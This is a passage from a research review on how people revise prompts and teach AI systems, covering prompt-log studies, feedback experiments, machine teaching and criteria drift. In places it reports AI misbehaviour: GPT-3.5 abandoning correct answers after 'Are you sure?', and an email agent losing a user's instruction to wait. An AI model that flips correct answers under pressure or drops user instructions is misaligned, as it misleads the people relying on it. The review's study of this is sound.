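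They also drew broad conclusions from single failures. This is risky because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a prompt fails in 30% of runs, and someone who sees a failure makes an edit that has no effect. The next run still has a 70% chance of succeeding, which would make the edit seem to have fixed the problem. The chance that three runs in a row all succeed is still 34%, and it takes ten runs to bring it down to about 3%. A person can form many false beliefs this way about what a model responds to, each seemingly supported by a success.

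People still seem to work from one case. *Botender* (2025), which presents a tool for online communities to design chatbots together, cites 2025 research showing that people who are not AI experts often edit a prompt with a single scenario in mind. Its evidence that they fail to test other scenarios dates from 2023. It is less clear that the politeness has lasted, since the people in the GPT-3 study had not had years of practice with chatbots.

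A related mistake is to blame the wording of a request when the problem is missing information. *Substance Beats Style* examines why beginning programming students fail to get working code from language models. They may not know the right technical terms, or they may not realise how much the model needs to be told. The researchers ran an experiment on the effect of technical vocabulary and traced how students edited their prompts after different failures. Poor vocabulary was correlated with failure but did not cause it, while the information in a prompt predicted success. Students also got stuck making trivial edits.

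These students were trying to fix a specification error, but they had misjudged what kind it was. Someone who thinks the model has misunderstood a word can keep trying better words for a long time without adding the missing fact. Similarly, asking the assistant to tidy the inbox "carefully" would not tell it which old messages matter.

### Asking the model what went wrong

An obvious way to find out why a chatbot made a mistake is to ask it, but the answer may not describe the actual cause, because the language model generates it as a new piece of text. The 2011 email prototype also answered "why" questions, but it calculated its answers from the same probabilities it used to sort the mail.

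Such an answer can still be useful. If the answer is that two lines of a prompt contradict each other, the user can read both lines and check. It is much less useful when the cause lies outside the text the model can see. Summer Yue believed that her agent had lost her instruction to wait when it compressed the session. An agent that has lost an instruction this way may have no record of the loss, which makes the loss hard for it to report.

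A model also can't reliably identify a requirement the user hasn't stated. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, a strong model that couldn't see a real user's complaint often failed to prefer an answer that fixed it. A model that can't recognise the fix probably can't explain the fault either, though it could ask the user what was missing.

A capable model can also give a detailed but badly wrong diagnosis of a failure, even with the whole conversation to study. The Claude model that reread failed exchanges for Potts and Sudhof predicted that nearly all the failures would persist with a more capable AI, but newer models failed far less often. This is only indirect evidence about how well models explain their own mistakes, because Claude was judging another model's.

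A wrong diagnosis may still persuade people. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US defence research programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) wrote that explanations should persuade people only by helping them understand how an AI works and what mistakes it can make. A fluent explanation can persuade people without improving that understanding. In the music study, people distrusted the worst explanations because it seemed odd that loudness should matter so much, but a false explanation from a language model may contain nothing odd. The untaught AuPair users grew more confident without any explanation, so a plausible one could easily make people even more confident.

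A model's account of its failure is probably most useful as a guess to test. Mueller and colleagues suggest studying people's mental models by asking them to predict what an AI will decide, and a user can do much the same alone. Suppose the inbox assistant's explanation for archiving the electricity bill is that it looked like a newsletter. The woman could restore her original instruction, add a new bill with a glossy layout and a plain, forty-day-old letter about her passport, and ask the assistant several times which messages it would archive, without letting it move anything. If it would keep the glossy bill and archive the passport letter each time, its explanation was probably wrong or irrelevant.

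## Rewriting the instruction: what prompt logs show

Someone who thinks they know why an AI system failed still has to turn that idea into a better instruction. Prompt logs record this step in detail because every attempt leaves a new version of the text. Researchers can compare each version with the last to see what people changed, but the logs give much less evidence of why they changed it.

### Half a minute per edit

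In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) studied an internal IBM website where staff developed prompts for tasks such as answering questions from documents and writing database queries. They started with three weeks of records from 1,712 users in 2023 and picked out sessions with at least 20 prompts, most of them edited. They kept 57 sessions in which one person was clearly working towards one task, and labelled 1,523 edits by hand. The sample covers people who keep revising, so it can't show how many give up after one try.

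A typical session lasted 39 minutes, with about 32 seconds between prompts. In that time the user had to wait for the output, read it and edit the prompt, which left little time to work out what was wrong. Most edits were small, leaving the new prompt at least 70% similar to the one before. The most common type, about a third of all labels given to edits, changed the wording but kept the meaning, for example by turning a command into a question. Additions made up 27%, changes of meaning 18% and removals 15%.

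People edited the context (the documents, examples and questions that a prompt gives the model to work on) even more often than the instructions. Some of these edits were tests, in which users got an instruction working on one document and then swapped in others to see if it still worked. The website also added each output to the end of the prompt, so continuing a practice conversation with the model counted as adding context.

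In 22% of edits, people changed two or more things at once. Nearly half of these combined a change to the context with a change to the instruction. If the next output was better, the reason could have been the new wording or an easier document. People also changed the model's settings alongside a fifth of all edits, and they used a median of three models per session.

About 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one. The rate was 8 or 9% for edits to the task, the context or the output format, but 25% for edits to the output's length and 40% for instructions for handling questions the model can't answer. Desmond and Brachman suggest that people may forget how earlier versions performed, or may be unsure what will help. Developers do seem to have trouble keeping track of their changes. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists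 questions they ask about their prompts, including whether a change affected the prompt's behaviour and which version produced a particular run. But undoing an edit can also be sensible. For example, an instruction to say "I don't know" might stop a model from answering questions it used to answer, which would be a good reason to remove the instruction.

### Prompts that grow

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tracks prompts over the life of software projects rather than within a single sitting. It covers 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects whose programs send prompts to a language model. Each project had at least ten contributors and six months of development.

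Additions were again more common than removals, at 30% of changes against 9%. Of the edits developers made to a particular component of a prompt, 60% were to a detailed instruction or constraint on how to do the task. They changed the main task only twice. Developers mostly keep the original request and add conditions to it, as the woman with the inbox did with "never archive bills".

Fiction prompts grow in much the same way. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) grouped story requests from WildChat into 24,291 families of near-copies and had a language model label about 166,000 edits. Additions and continuations made up 45% of the edits, and removals made up 11%.

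Old text left in a prompt can contradict later edits. In one of the software projects, a developer cut the chunk size for generated code from 400 lines to 150 but left a closing instruction to write the next 400. Another prompt included an instruction to make chapters "not short", and someone later added "Keep it short!" Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 cases in which a change had introduced an inconsistency, about 1% of the changes. They checked only candidates picked out by a language model, which may have missed some.

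Developers rarely recorded why they changed a prompt. Programmers save their work in batches called commits, each with a short message. Only 204 of the 931 messages in the study (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change. Most of these were as vague as "Update prompts", and just 62 gave any detail. A developer who wonders whether an odd-looking clause still matters will usually find no explanation, which may be one reason people delete so little.

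It is harder to find out whether the edits worked. Tafreshipour and colleagues could test only seven of 101 projects with documented prompt changes. Many of the others had no tests for the parts that used a language model, or depended on user input and databases the researchers couldn't reconstruct. In four of the seven, the output changed as the developer intended. In two it stayed the same, and in one it changed in a way the developer hadn't asked for. With so few projects, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

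### Asking again in the same words

Transform Code is a feature of the software Google's developers use to write programs. A developer selects some lines of code, types a short request such as "simplify this", and accepts or discards the suggested change. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of logs from regular users.

After discarding a suggestion, developers most often started typing in the code themselves (34%). In 24% of cases, they asked Transform Code again. About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous request word for word, within ten minutes and for the same code. Rarely, a developer repeated a request up to 13 times. When developers reworded a request for the same task, they usually changed very little.

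Nam and colleagues treat these repeats as a sign of difficulty. They also suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the likely benefit. That seems reasonable, since typing a change of a few lines may be quicker than describing it properly.

To find out what the failed requests lacked, the researchers had to know what the developers had wanted. In 52 cases, developers had submitted their own corrected code. For another 107, the researchers looked at the code half an hour after a repeated request and checked by hand that the developer had by then made the change. They set some cases aside for a later test and dropped requests that only asked for documentation or simple renaming, which left 72 to analyse. They found five kinds of missing information:

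| Missing information | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector", without the type of result |
| Method | 28 | "replace with read -r-p", without how to store the user's answer |
| Purpose | 12 | "make it simpler", without the behaviour that had to stay the same |
| Background about the rest of the code | 11 | A request to add a library, without its location |
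| Location or scope | 6 | "surround values with #", without which values |

Some requests lacked two of these, and five seemed to lack nothing.

A language model that could see the desired code then rewrote all 72 requests, and Transform Code produced the right change for 43 of them. Some of the remaining changes were too irregular to describe briefly, and some were beyond the tool even with a good instruction. In a few cases, the tool's new suggestion looked better than the developer's final code. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*, a later version of the study, describes frequent re-prompting as a sign of struggle "in communicating intent". That is a fair description of the 43 cases but probably not of all the others.

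Nam and colleagues also built AutoPrompter to fill the gaps without seeing the desired code. It takes the request, the surrounding code and the failed suggestion, and writes several fuller requests based on the five kinds of missing information. When given "simplify this", Transform Code had produced simpler code that no longer did the same job. AutoPrompter rewrote the request as an instruction to replace a loop with a more concise way of building a list, and the new code was shorter and still worked.

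AutoPrompter fixed nine of the 33 failed requests in the test (27%). When the researchers let it see the desired code, it fixed about 37%. So, at least in this small sample, a careful reader could have used the code on the screen to fill most of the gaps that better wording could fix.

AutoPrompter reached the 27% by choosing the rewritten request whose result differed most from the suggestion the developer had rejected. It fixed only 17% when it chose the request it judged most promising. A rejection gives the system useful information even when the developer doesn't explain it.

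### What separated the edits that worked

Unlike the developers at Google, the students in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) could not choose to write the code themselves. The researchers gave 120 students who had passed one introductory programming course eight problems each from a set of 48. For each problem, the student saw a few inputs with the correct outputs and described in English what the program should do. Codex, an OpenAI model first released in 2021, wrote the program from this description, and a website ran it on the examples and highlighted any that failed.

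The website did the checking and showed students every failure on the examples, so the experiment could test how well people rewrite a prompt once they know something is wrong. Students eventually solved 57% of the problems, but only 24% of their attempts succeeded. One student solved a problem after 32 attempts, and another gave up after 26. Seventy-two students edited a prompt and got the same faulty program back at least once, and this happened in 70 of the 340 problems that students gave up on. Students didn't measurably improve during the session, as those who met a problem last did no better on it than those who met it first.

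When students solved a problem after several tries, their final prompt was on average nine words longer than their first. *Substance Beats Style* examined what those extra words contributed, using 303 sequences of prompts from 80 of the students. The researchers broke each problem into clues, or facts about what the program had to do. In a problem about totaling a grocery bill, one clue was that the answer should have two decimal places. One student left this out of the first description and failed some of the tests, then added a sentence about rounding and passed.

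The last prompt in a sequence succeeded 86% of the time when it contained all the clues and 40% of the time when it lacked at least one. This gap probably overstates the effect of the clues, because the researchers chose them partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. Students who understood a problem well would also be more likely to include all the clues.

The evidence from students who got stuck is more convincing. When an edit led back to a wrong result the student had already seen, the sequence ended in success only 30% of the time, compared with 72% for other sequences. Most edits in these loops reworked information already in the prompt. Of the 44 sequences that broke out of a loop, 33 did so when the student added a clue or more detail about one, and only seven after a trivial edit. Students may have kept rewording because of how they thought the system worked. In Nguyen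 and colleagues' interviews, 46 of the students guessed that it looked for keywords, which would make it sensible to keep trying new ones.

The website marked a few prompts as correct despite missing clues because the students had written the answers to the examples into the description. These overfitted specifications produced programs that gave the right answers for those inputs but would not work on others.

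Codex is very old, and a current model would probably guess that a grocery bill needs two decimal places. It would have more trouble with facts that follow no convention, such as which of a person's old letters still matter.

### "Make it better"

People can also ask for an improvement without saying what is wrong. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague and targeted feedback over 12 turns, with 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and difficult mathematics. They used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The vague prompts asked the model to improve, better or refine its last output. The targeted ones named a direction, such as more practical ideas, faster code or a more detailed explanation of each step. A script repeated the same request at every turn regardless of the output, so even the targeted feedback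 never pointed out a mistake.

The models changed scientific ideas mostly in the early turns and were making only small adjustments by about the fifth. Requests for novelty made the ideas more original at first but less feasible over time. Requests for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to the maximum feasibility score by the eighth turn.

In programming, later turns mostly made the code worse. The stronger models did best on their first attempt, when Claude passed the tests in up to 90% of cases, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. When the feedback was vague, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

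Later turns helped in mathematics, where Claude's accuracy rose from 32% to 45% over the 12 turns. Asking for more detail on each step worked best, and three of the models reached 74 to 82% by the end. Asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%. These figures may be unreliable, because a Gemini model marked the answers and, when asked for more detail, the small Llama model finished ahead of Claude on problems that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

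The programming results are probably worse than people would see in ordinary use. After the first turn, the models received only their previous output and the request to improve it, not the original problem, so they had no reliable information about which features of the program to keep. When someone asks for improvements in the same conversation, the original request normally stays in view. But people who paste an AI's output into a new chat and ask for a better version create much the same conditions as the experiment.

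When Javaji and colleagues kept asking Claude for faster code, the code's score for pragmatism, meaning how well the solution suits the size of the problem, fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of ten. This is a clear exception to their conclusion that targeted feedback changes the quality it names without large side effects.

Vague feedback can also do harm when the original question is still in view. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions on subjects with common misconceptions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from about 70% to 45% after a single follow-up. The model apologised every time and often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When the researchers repeated the question instead, accuracy rose from 69% to 74% over ten rounds. Newer models may be less likely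 to give up a correct answer, but "Are you sure?" still suggests a mistake without identifying one, even when the answer is correct.

### What each edit can repair

The same few edits turn up throughout these studies, and they repair different faults.

| Edit | What it can repair | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | A specification error that left out a requirement | It may cover only the case that prompted it, or contradict an older rule. |
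| Restate the request | An ambiguous phrase, or sometimes an execution error in which the system overlooked an instruction | It can't supply a missing fact. |
| Add context | A specification error caused by leaving out background that the person took for granted | The person has to realise that the system lacks it. |
| Ask for more of one quality | A result that falls short in a way the person can name | Other qualities may get worse. |
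| Undo the last change | A regression caused by that change | The original fault is still there. |
| Send the same request again | An execution error that happens only on some runs | The same error can return next time. |

Restating an instruction is sometimes the right repair. In one of the student problems, the program had to add up the masses of planets using a table called "planets". A student wrote the condition "if the key is a planet", and the model's program checked whether each entry was in the table, which was true of all of them. Clearer wording might have fixed this, but adding another fact wouldn't have helped because the description already contained every clue.

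But rewording and resending are also the easiest things to try, and luck can make either seem to work. The students resubmitted an unchanged prompt in 107 cases and succeeded in eight.

A new rule can fill a gap in the instructions, but it may only repeat what the person has already said. The "hard rule" that Summer Yue's agent wrote for itself, for example, repeated an instruction she had already given.

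### What a log can't show about intent

People often edit a prompt to get something new rather than to fix a failure. In the story prompts, users most often changed the plot, and they also swapped one character for another or moved the same story into a different fictional universe. They may have liked the first story and wanted another. In the software projects, about 60% of the commits that changed a prompt added a feature, and only 19% fixed a bug. This split is very rough, because a language model sorted the commits with a method that is only about 51% accurate.

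Users can also take the same action for different reasons. Deshmukh and colleagues found that users sent the same text again 17% of the time after ChatGPT refused a sensitive story request, compared with 8% when it had not refused. Someone who resends a refused request is probably trying to get past the refusal, but someone who resends one that worked may just want a second version. At Google, developers' most common action after accepting a suggestion from Transform Code was to delete something (33%), so acceptance doesn't show that they were satisfied.

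Logs also record related attempts as separate conversations. Deshmukh and colleagues found that for 94% of edited story prompts, the closest earlier version was in a different conversation. Their method makes a high figure likely because it looks for near-copies of whole prompts and leaves out follow-ups such as "make it about a cat". Even so, this separation affects the count of invisible failures by Potts and Sudhof, who also used WildChat. If a user dislikes an answer, opens a new chat and pastes in a corrected prompt, the data would show two conversations without a complaint.

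The IBM records don't even show whether a session ended because the last prompt worked or because the user lost patience. Nguyen and colleagues could tell when students had given up, because the website tested every program.

Reading the whole conversation doesn't always reveal what a person wants. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) used WildChat to test whether a language model could predict the changes users would ask for after it had produced a piece of work. Some requests were inherently difficult to predict. The log would look the same whether a user had wanted the change from the start without mentioning it or had thought of it only after seeing the output.

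## Teaching by example, and changing one's mind about what is wanted

People can often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Few cooks could define "recipe" precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition, but almost anyone can sort web pages by whether they contain a recipe. Interactive machine teaching relies on this ability. Ramos, Meek and colleagues describe it in *Interactive machine teaching* as a process for people who know a subject but not machine learning. The teacher plans which examples to use, explains what matters about them, reviews what the model gets wrong, and plans again.

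### Repairing a recipe classifier

Simard and Amershi described the repair work as an algorithm. The teacher looks for a page that the model gets wrong, adds it to the training examples with the correct label, and trains the model again. If the model now gets every training example right, the teacher looks for another mistake. If it doesn't, either someone has mislabelled a page or the model lacks the information to tell two kinds of page apart. The teacher then corrects the label or adds a feature, a measurement of the page that the model can use.

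Suppose a recipe classifier accepts restaurant reviews. Its only feature comes from a list of food words such as "garlic" and "butter". Simard and Amershi give a formula for features of this kind, which a teacher can create just by supplying the list:

feature = log(1 + number of times the listed words occur)

A recipe and a review that each contain seven food words both get the value log 8, or about 2.08 using natural logarithms. Because the values are the same, the model has to accept both pages or reject both, however many labelled reviews the teacher adds.

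The teacher compares the two pages and notices that the recipe gives instructions. She makes a second list, with words such as "preheat" and "tablespoon". The recipe contains seven of these as well, so its second feature is also 2.08. The review contains none, so its second feature is log 1, or zero. After training, the model might accept a page when the first feature plus twice the second is more than 3. It would then accept the recipe, which scores 6.24, and reject the review, which scores 2.08.

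Other causes would need other repairs. If a restaurant page ends with the chef's recipe for soup and the teacher had hurriedly labelled it "not a recipe", she should change the label. If the model already had the second feature but had trained on too few reviews to give it enough weight, she should add more examples. She can use the algorithm's results to choose a repair, because a model that still fails on a page it has trained on probably needs something other than more pages like it. Someone who adds an example to a chatbot prompt has no such test for telling a specification error from an execution error.

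Simard and Amershi also argue that features chosen for their meaning are "immune to over-training". A teacher would prefer the word "recipe" to the word "the" as a clue, even if "the" worked better on the training pages, because she can imagine pages she hasn't labelled. This is a real advantage, but "immune" is too strong a word. In their own algorithm, the teacher adds a feature in response to a particular mistake, and a teacher who has just read three pizzeria reviews may well think of words that identify only pizzeria reviews.

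Finding the next mistake is the most important step for hidden failures, but Simard and Amershi say that doing this effectively is beyond the scope of their paper. They do suggest searching by meaning instead of sampling pages at random, though the teacher has to think of what to search for. For example, a teacher who searches for "source of proteins" might discover insect recipes, which are so rare that a random sample would probably miss them.

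Software can suggest where to look for a model's mistakes. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, asked 20 employees of a technology company to find mistakes by models that detected construction workers in video and judged how large they appeared. The models were more than 90% accurate, so most images contained no mistake. Everyone could search the images with written queries, and half also had charts of the models' predictions. One chart compared two models. When one model detected a worker in an image and the other didn't, at least one of them was wrong. People with the charts found more mistakes, and more kinds of mistake, than those without. No one retrained the models, so the study can't show whether finding these mistakes led to better models. Comparing models also can't reveal a mistake that both make.

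### What novices think they have taught

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 people recruited online used their phones to teach a model to tell apart three similar household objects, such as spice jars. They took 30 photos of each object, trained the model, tested it on 15 new photos, and then repeated the process from scratch. The researchers asked for a model that would recognise the objects "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and offered an extra $3 if the second attempt was better.

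Most people had a reasonable idea of how to teach. In the first round, 77 of them varied their training photos, usually by changing the distance or the angle. The other 23 took near-identical photos, and five of those said consistency was important. People were less careful when they tested the model. Thirty didn't vary their test photos at all, and only six varied the lighting, compared with 19 in training.

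The second attempt was no better than the first, with the average F-score on people's own test photos going from 0.746 to 0.749. Before retraining, 22 people said they would change nothing, and their models had averaged 0.98. Those scores may be a poor guide to how the models would do elsewhere, because a model can score well when the test photos closely resemble the training photos. The remaining 78 people averaged about 0.68 on the first attempt, so many of them must have seen mistakes, but 19 people said they had no idea what to change.

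The only clear change between the rounds was that fewer people varied the background in the second. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants were trying to match their training photos to their test photos. If so, they were overfitting their specification on purpose, since a narrower set of photos can raise the score a person sees while making the model less useful in another room.

Many participants also assumed that the model would read the words on the packaging. It used only visual patterns, but photographing the label still made sense because a logo often distinguishes one cereal box from another. Someone could therefore get good results and have no reason to question the assumption. The mistake would matter if the manufacturer redesigned the box but kept the name.

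*Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021) describes cases in which children's own tests did not correct a false belief. Three children trained an image classifier by moving coloured shapes in a wave, and some thought it had learned to recognise the movement. They found no problems when they tested it, but it went wrong when they demonstrated it to the group. Another child, John, set out to build an origami recogniser and noticed that its answers fluctuated when an adult tried it. He fixed this by covering the camera completely with a sticker, so that no background was visible. The classifier became reliable, but only because it now had the easier task of identifying colours.

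Teaching by example is difficult partly because the same example can affect different learners differently. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 800 people and two simple algorithms. Each person saw a map with regions in three colours and taught the algorithm by choosing points on it. The program drew the algorithm's current boundaries over the map, so every mistake was visible. The nearest-neighbour algorithm gives each place the colour of the closest example, so a new point affects only the area around it. A decision tree divides the map with a series of if-then rules, and a new point can change those rules and move a boundary some distance away.

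Göpfert and colleagues call an algorithm intuitive if people get better at teaching it within a short session, without any explanation. They report first evidence that intuition affects how well people work with a learner. While choosing the algorithms, they found that even the simplest were difficult at first for people who didn't know machine learning. People can evidently struggle to choose a useful example even when they know the right answer and can see all the errors.

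Neural networks are harder to predict. In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) listened to 12 novices think aloud as they taught one to recognise sketches. The novices used very different strategies, and how much their drawings varied affected how well the network did. The order of the sketches also mattered, especially early on. Making simple changes to a drawing helped people understand the network's behaviour, but some of that behaviour came from general properties of neural networks and confused them. An early success or failure may therefore mislead a teacher, because it can depend on which sketch came first.

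### Requirements that people discover by looking

In most of these experiments, people knew what they wanted but had trouble conveying it, whereas in many ordinary tasks they are still deciding what they want. Simard and Amershi describe a teacher building a classifier for web pages about gardening. She labels the pages of botanical gardens as gardening, then later decides that they don't belong. Her labels for those pages were correct when she made them, but they are all wrong now because her standard has changed.

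Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues named this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). They had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave only 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. Carelessness could explain some of the changes, but careless slips made at the same rate in both sessions should move about as many pages from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". For six of the nine experts, the changes were too lopsided for chance to be a likely explanation, so their idea of the category had apparently shifted.

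Such shifts leave old labels that contradict new ones, much as old lines in a prompt can contradict later edits. In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people labelled pages more consistently when they could also sort them into named groups within each label. The gardening teacher could put botanical gardens in their own group from the start and, if she changed her mind, move the whole group at once instead of finding and relabelling every page. The groups give the learning algorithm no extra information, as Simard and Amershi point out, but they let the teacher reverse a decision with little work.

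She could try to settle all the borderline cases beforehand, but Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) write in *Revolt* that comprehensive labelling guidelines are often prohibitive to create "even for seemingly simple concepts". When the guidelines are incomplete, labellers interpret the concept differently. Screening out careless workers doesn't solve this, because careful ones disagree too.

Shankar and colleagues found a similar difficulty with language models in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which introduced the term criteria drift. Nine practitioners graded a model's outputs using a tool that helped turn their criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen.

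This is the best argument for the revision loop. If a person doesn't have a requirement until they see an output that lacks it, they could not have included it in the first instruction, and reviewing that instruction without running it would not have revealed the gap. The woman with the inbox might have spent an hour on her original request and still not thought about receipts. In such cases, people find out what they want through the loop, so a poor first instruction doesn't mean they were lazy.

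However, the gardening teacher reconsiders botanical gardens only if one turns up among the pages she looks at. When people would recognize a requirement only after seeing a particular case, they can miss it as easily as a failure that occurs only in that case.

### What 11,579 coding sessions show

The largest body of evidence on this comes from programmers. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 74,998 messages from 899 developers who used the AI assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot and had saved their chats in public code repositories. A language model labelled the purpose of each message, and a message could have several labels. Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code and 7.2% redirected the assistant when its code ran but missed what the developer meant. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers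 refine a specification as they go and seldom set out the complete task at the start.

The 5.9% is weaker support for this than it looks. Sessions averaged 6.48 messages, so even if every developer had begun with a complete request for something new and then made only small adjustments, such requests would have made up just 15% of all messages. Only 16% of opening messages asked for something new, since many sessions began with questions, bugs or changes to existing code.

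Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones and more often supplied background information and rules for the assistant's behaviour. Redirections rose from 0.7% of opening messages to 8.4% of later ones. So developers did try to set the task up, then added to it when they saw the result. Some later messages, such as "Nope, still gray", were very short and made sense only given what the assistant had just done.

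Developers at work also seem to start with short messages. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) covers 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains programming software, in which the first message averaged 31 words. That is too short to describe a complicated task, but it may be enough for a small one when the agent can read the project. About half the sessions had no second message, so any revision happened elsewhere or not at all.

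These records show that specifications grow during the work, but they rarely show whether the person's standard changed. Tang and colleagues found examples of both possibilities. One developer complained that the assistant was ignoring a file of preferences, so the requirement was old. Another asked the assistant to convert the program back to a software library it had used before, which looks more like a change of mind. A third had added a field to one part of a program and wanted another part updated to match. That requirement was new, but it came from a change in the software, not in the developer's taste.

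The labelling method can't reliably separate these cases. The language model that labelled the messages had only the previous exchange for context, so it could not check a request against anything the developer had said before that. Changes of mind may also be more common in the sample than in most professional work, because about two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, who could change the goal without asking anyone. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a later study of 20,574 sessions, notes that the earlier analysis did not establish where the friction between developers and assistants comes from.

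*SWE-chat* (2026) does try to separate the two, by sorting whole sessions with coding agents according to the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting the agent's output while the goal stays the same. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, made up only 4.6% of sessions in which developers left nearly all the coding to the agent, a lower share than in other sessions.

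This suggests that most correction serves a goal the person already had. But a good deal of criteria drift can go unnoticed when the goal stays the same. A developer may want a booking page throughout but decide only after seeing it that the dates should come first. Anyone reading the transcript would probably call that nitpicking. The share of developers who change their minds is low when agents do nearly all the coding. Those developers may have had simpler goals, or they may have looked at less of the work and so had fewer occasions to reconsider.

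### Discovery or accommodation

A changed standard isn't always a better one. The woman with the inbox might decide to keep receipts because she has remembered her tax return, in which case she has discovered something she needs. But if the assistant keeps leaving delivery notices in her inbox, whatever instructions she writes, she might decide after a month that she doesn't mind them. She may have found them useful, or she may have lowered her standard to fit what the assistant does. Either way she stops complaining, and the loop appears to have succeeded.

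The web page experiment shows that standards can shift without any such pressure. The experts were labelling ordinary pages, with no AI output to get used to, and most of them still changed. The experiment doesn't show that their second set of labels was better than the first. After four weeks, some of them may have forgotten how they decided the borderline cases.

Accommodation is more plausible when the system helps write the standard. Tang and colleagues found that developers asked their assistants to produce planning documents and requirements, and later to check the code against them. If the original request was vague, the assistant had to fill in the gaps. A developer who approves the plan without much thought may treat the assistant's guesses as requirements, and code that matches the plan will pass the check even if it isn't what the developer would have chosen.

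The direction of a change is only partial evidence of whether it is an accommodation to the system. A new requirement that the system currently fails, such as keeping receipts, is unlikely to be one, because it makes more work for everyone. A relaxed requirement is more likely to be one, but people also discover that they asked for too much. A developer who drops a demand for support on old phones may have learned that none of the customers use one.

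An experiment could separate the two more clearly by changing which outputs people see. Suppose two groups use AI to summarise reports, and one group's system writes long summaries while the other's writes short ones. At the start, both groups accept 40% of a common set of long summaries. A week later, the group that gets long summaries accepts 70% of them and the other group accepts 45%. The difference shows that exposure changed people's standards, but not why. People may have found the extra detail useful or got used to it.

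The groups then swap systems for another week. The second group will probably become more accepting of long summaries under either explanation, so the first group's results are more informative. If its members had discovered that the detail was useful, they should still accept about 70% of the long summaries. If they had only adapted to the summaries they were given, the figure should fall back towards 45%. Acceptance could also stay high out of habit, so the researchers would need to check whether the long summaries helped people do something, such as answer questions about the reports correctly. It would also help to offer a choice between the two lengths, because people who tolerated long summaries only for lack of an alternative should then pick the short ones.

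Someone revising a prompt alone could do a rough version of this. They would save twenty early outputs with their verdicts, then judge them again after a few weeks of revision without looking at the old verdicts. They would show the outputs they had changed their mind about to a colleague who knows what the work is for but has never used the system. If the colleague mostly agrees with the new verdicts, the person has probably learned something about the task, but if the colleague sides with the old ones, the person has more likely got used to the system.

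## Checking whether the revision worked

After adding "never archive bills", the woman with the inbox ran the assistant again and saw that it didn't archive the electricity bill. She now knows that the new line worked for one message on one run. To find out whether her instructions work in general, she has to check other messages, probably more than she would expect.

Suppose a fault affects 2% of messages. The formula used earlier, 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, gives these chances of catching it at least once:

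| Outputs inspected | Reader recognises every fault | Reader recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

Someone who reads 50 outputs and finds nothing wrong can rule out fault rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out the 2% fault. If the true rate were 6%, a run of 50 faultless outputs would still happen almost 5% of the time. If the reader recognises only half the faults they see, the limit rises to nearly 12%.

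Yang and colleagues use a version of this formula that splits *p*, the share of faulty cases, into how often a requirement matters and how often the system breaks it when it does. If a requirement matters in 20% of cases and the system breaks it in half of those, *p* is 10%. A developer who notices every violation then has to check 29 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one, while a developer who misses half of the violations has to check 59.

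These figures assume that the cases are independent and typical of what the system will handle. Ten newsletters from one shop are closer to one independent case than to ten. Running the assistant on the same electricity bill ten times shows how reliably it handles that bill, but not how well it handles passport letters.

Checking more outputs doesn't help if the reader can't recognise the errors. While planning an experiment for *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked someone to review a language model's labels for passages from academic papers. The person agreed with nearly all the labels and suggested no changes. The researchers suspected that the text was too specialised for most people to judge, so they switched to tweets.

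### Revising without an answer key

The main experiment had 20 participants, mostly graduate students who used language models daily. Each wrote a prompt telling GPT-4o to rate tweets about COVID as the participant would, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They worked in a spreadsheet where they could read the model's ratings, change the rules, add examples and draw a new sample of tweets. They rated 50 tweets by hand only after revising the prompt at least four times, and the researchers scored every version of the prompt against those ratings.

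| Group | Accuracy of first prompt | After four revisions | People who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54.2% | 55.3% | 9 of 20 |
| 10 tweets per round | 56.4% | 57.0% | 3 of 10 |
| 50 tweets per round | 52.0% | 53.6% | 6 of 10 |
| Saw the model's explanations | 59.0% | 56.3% | 2 of 8 |
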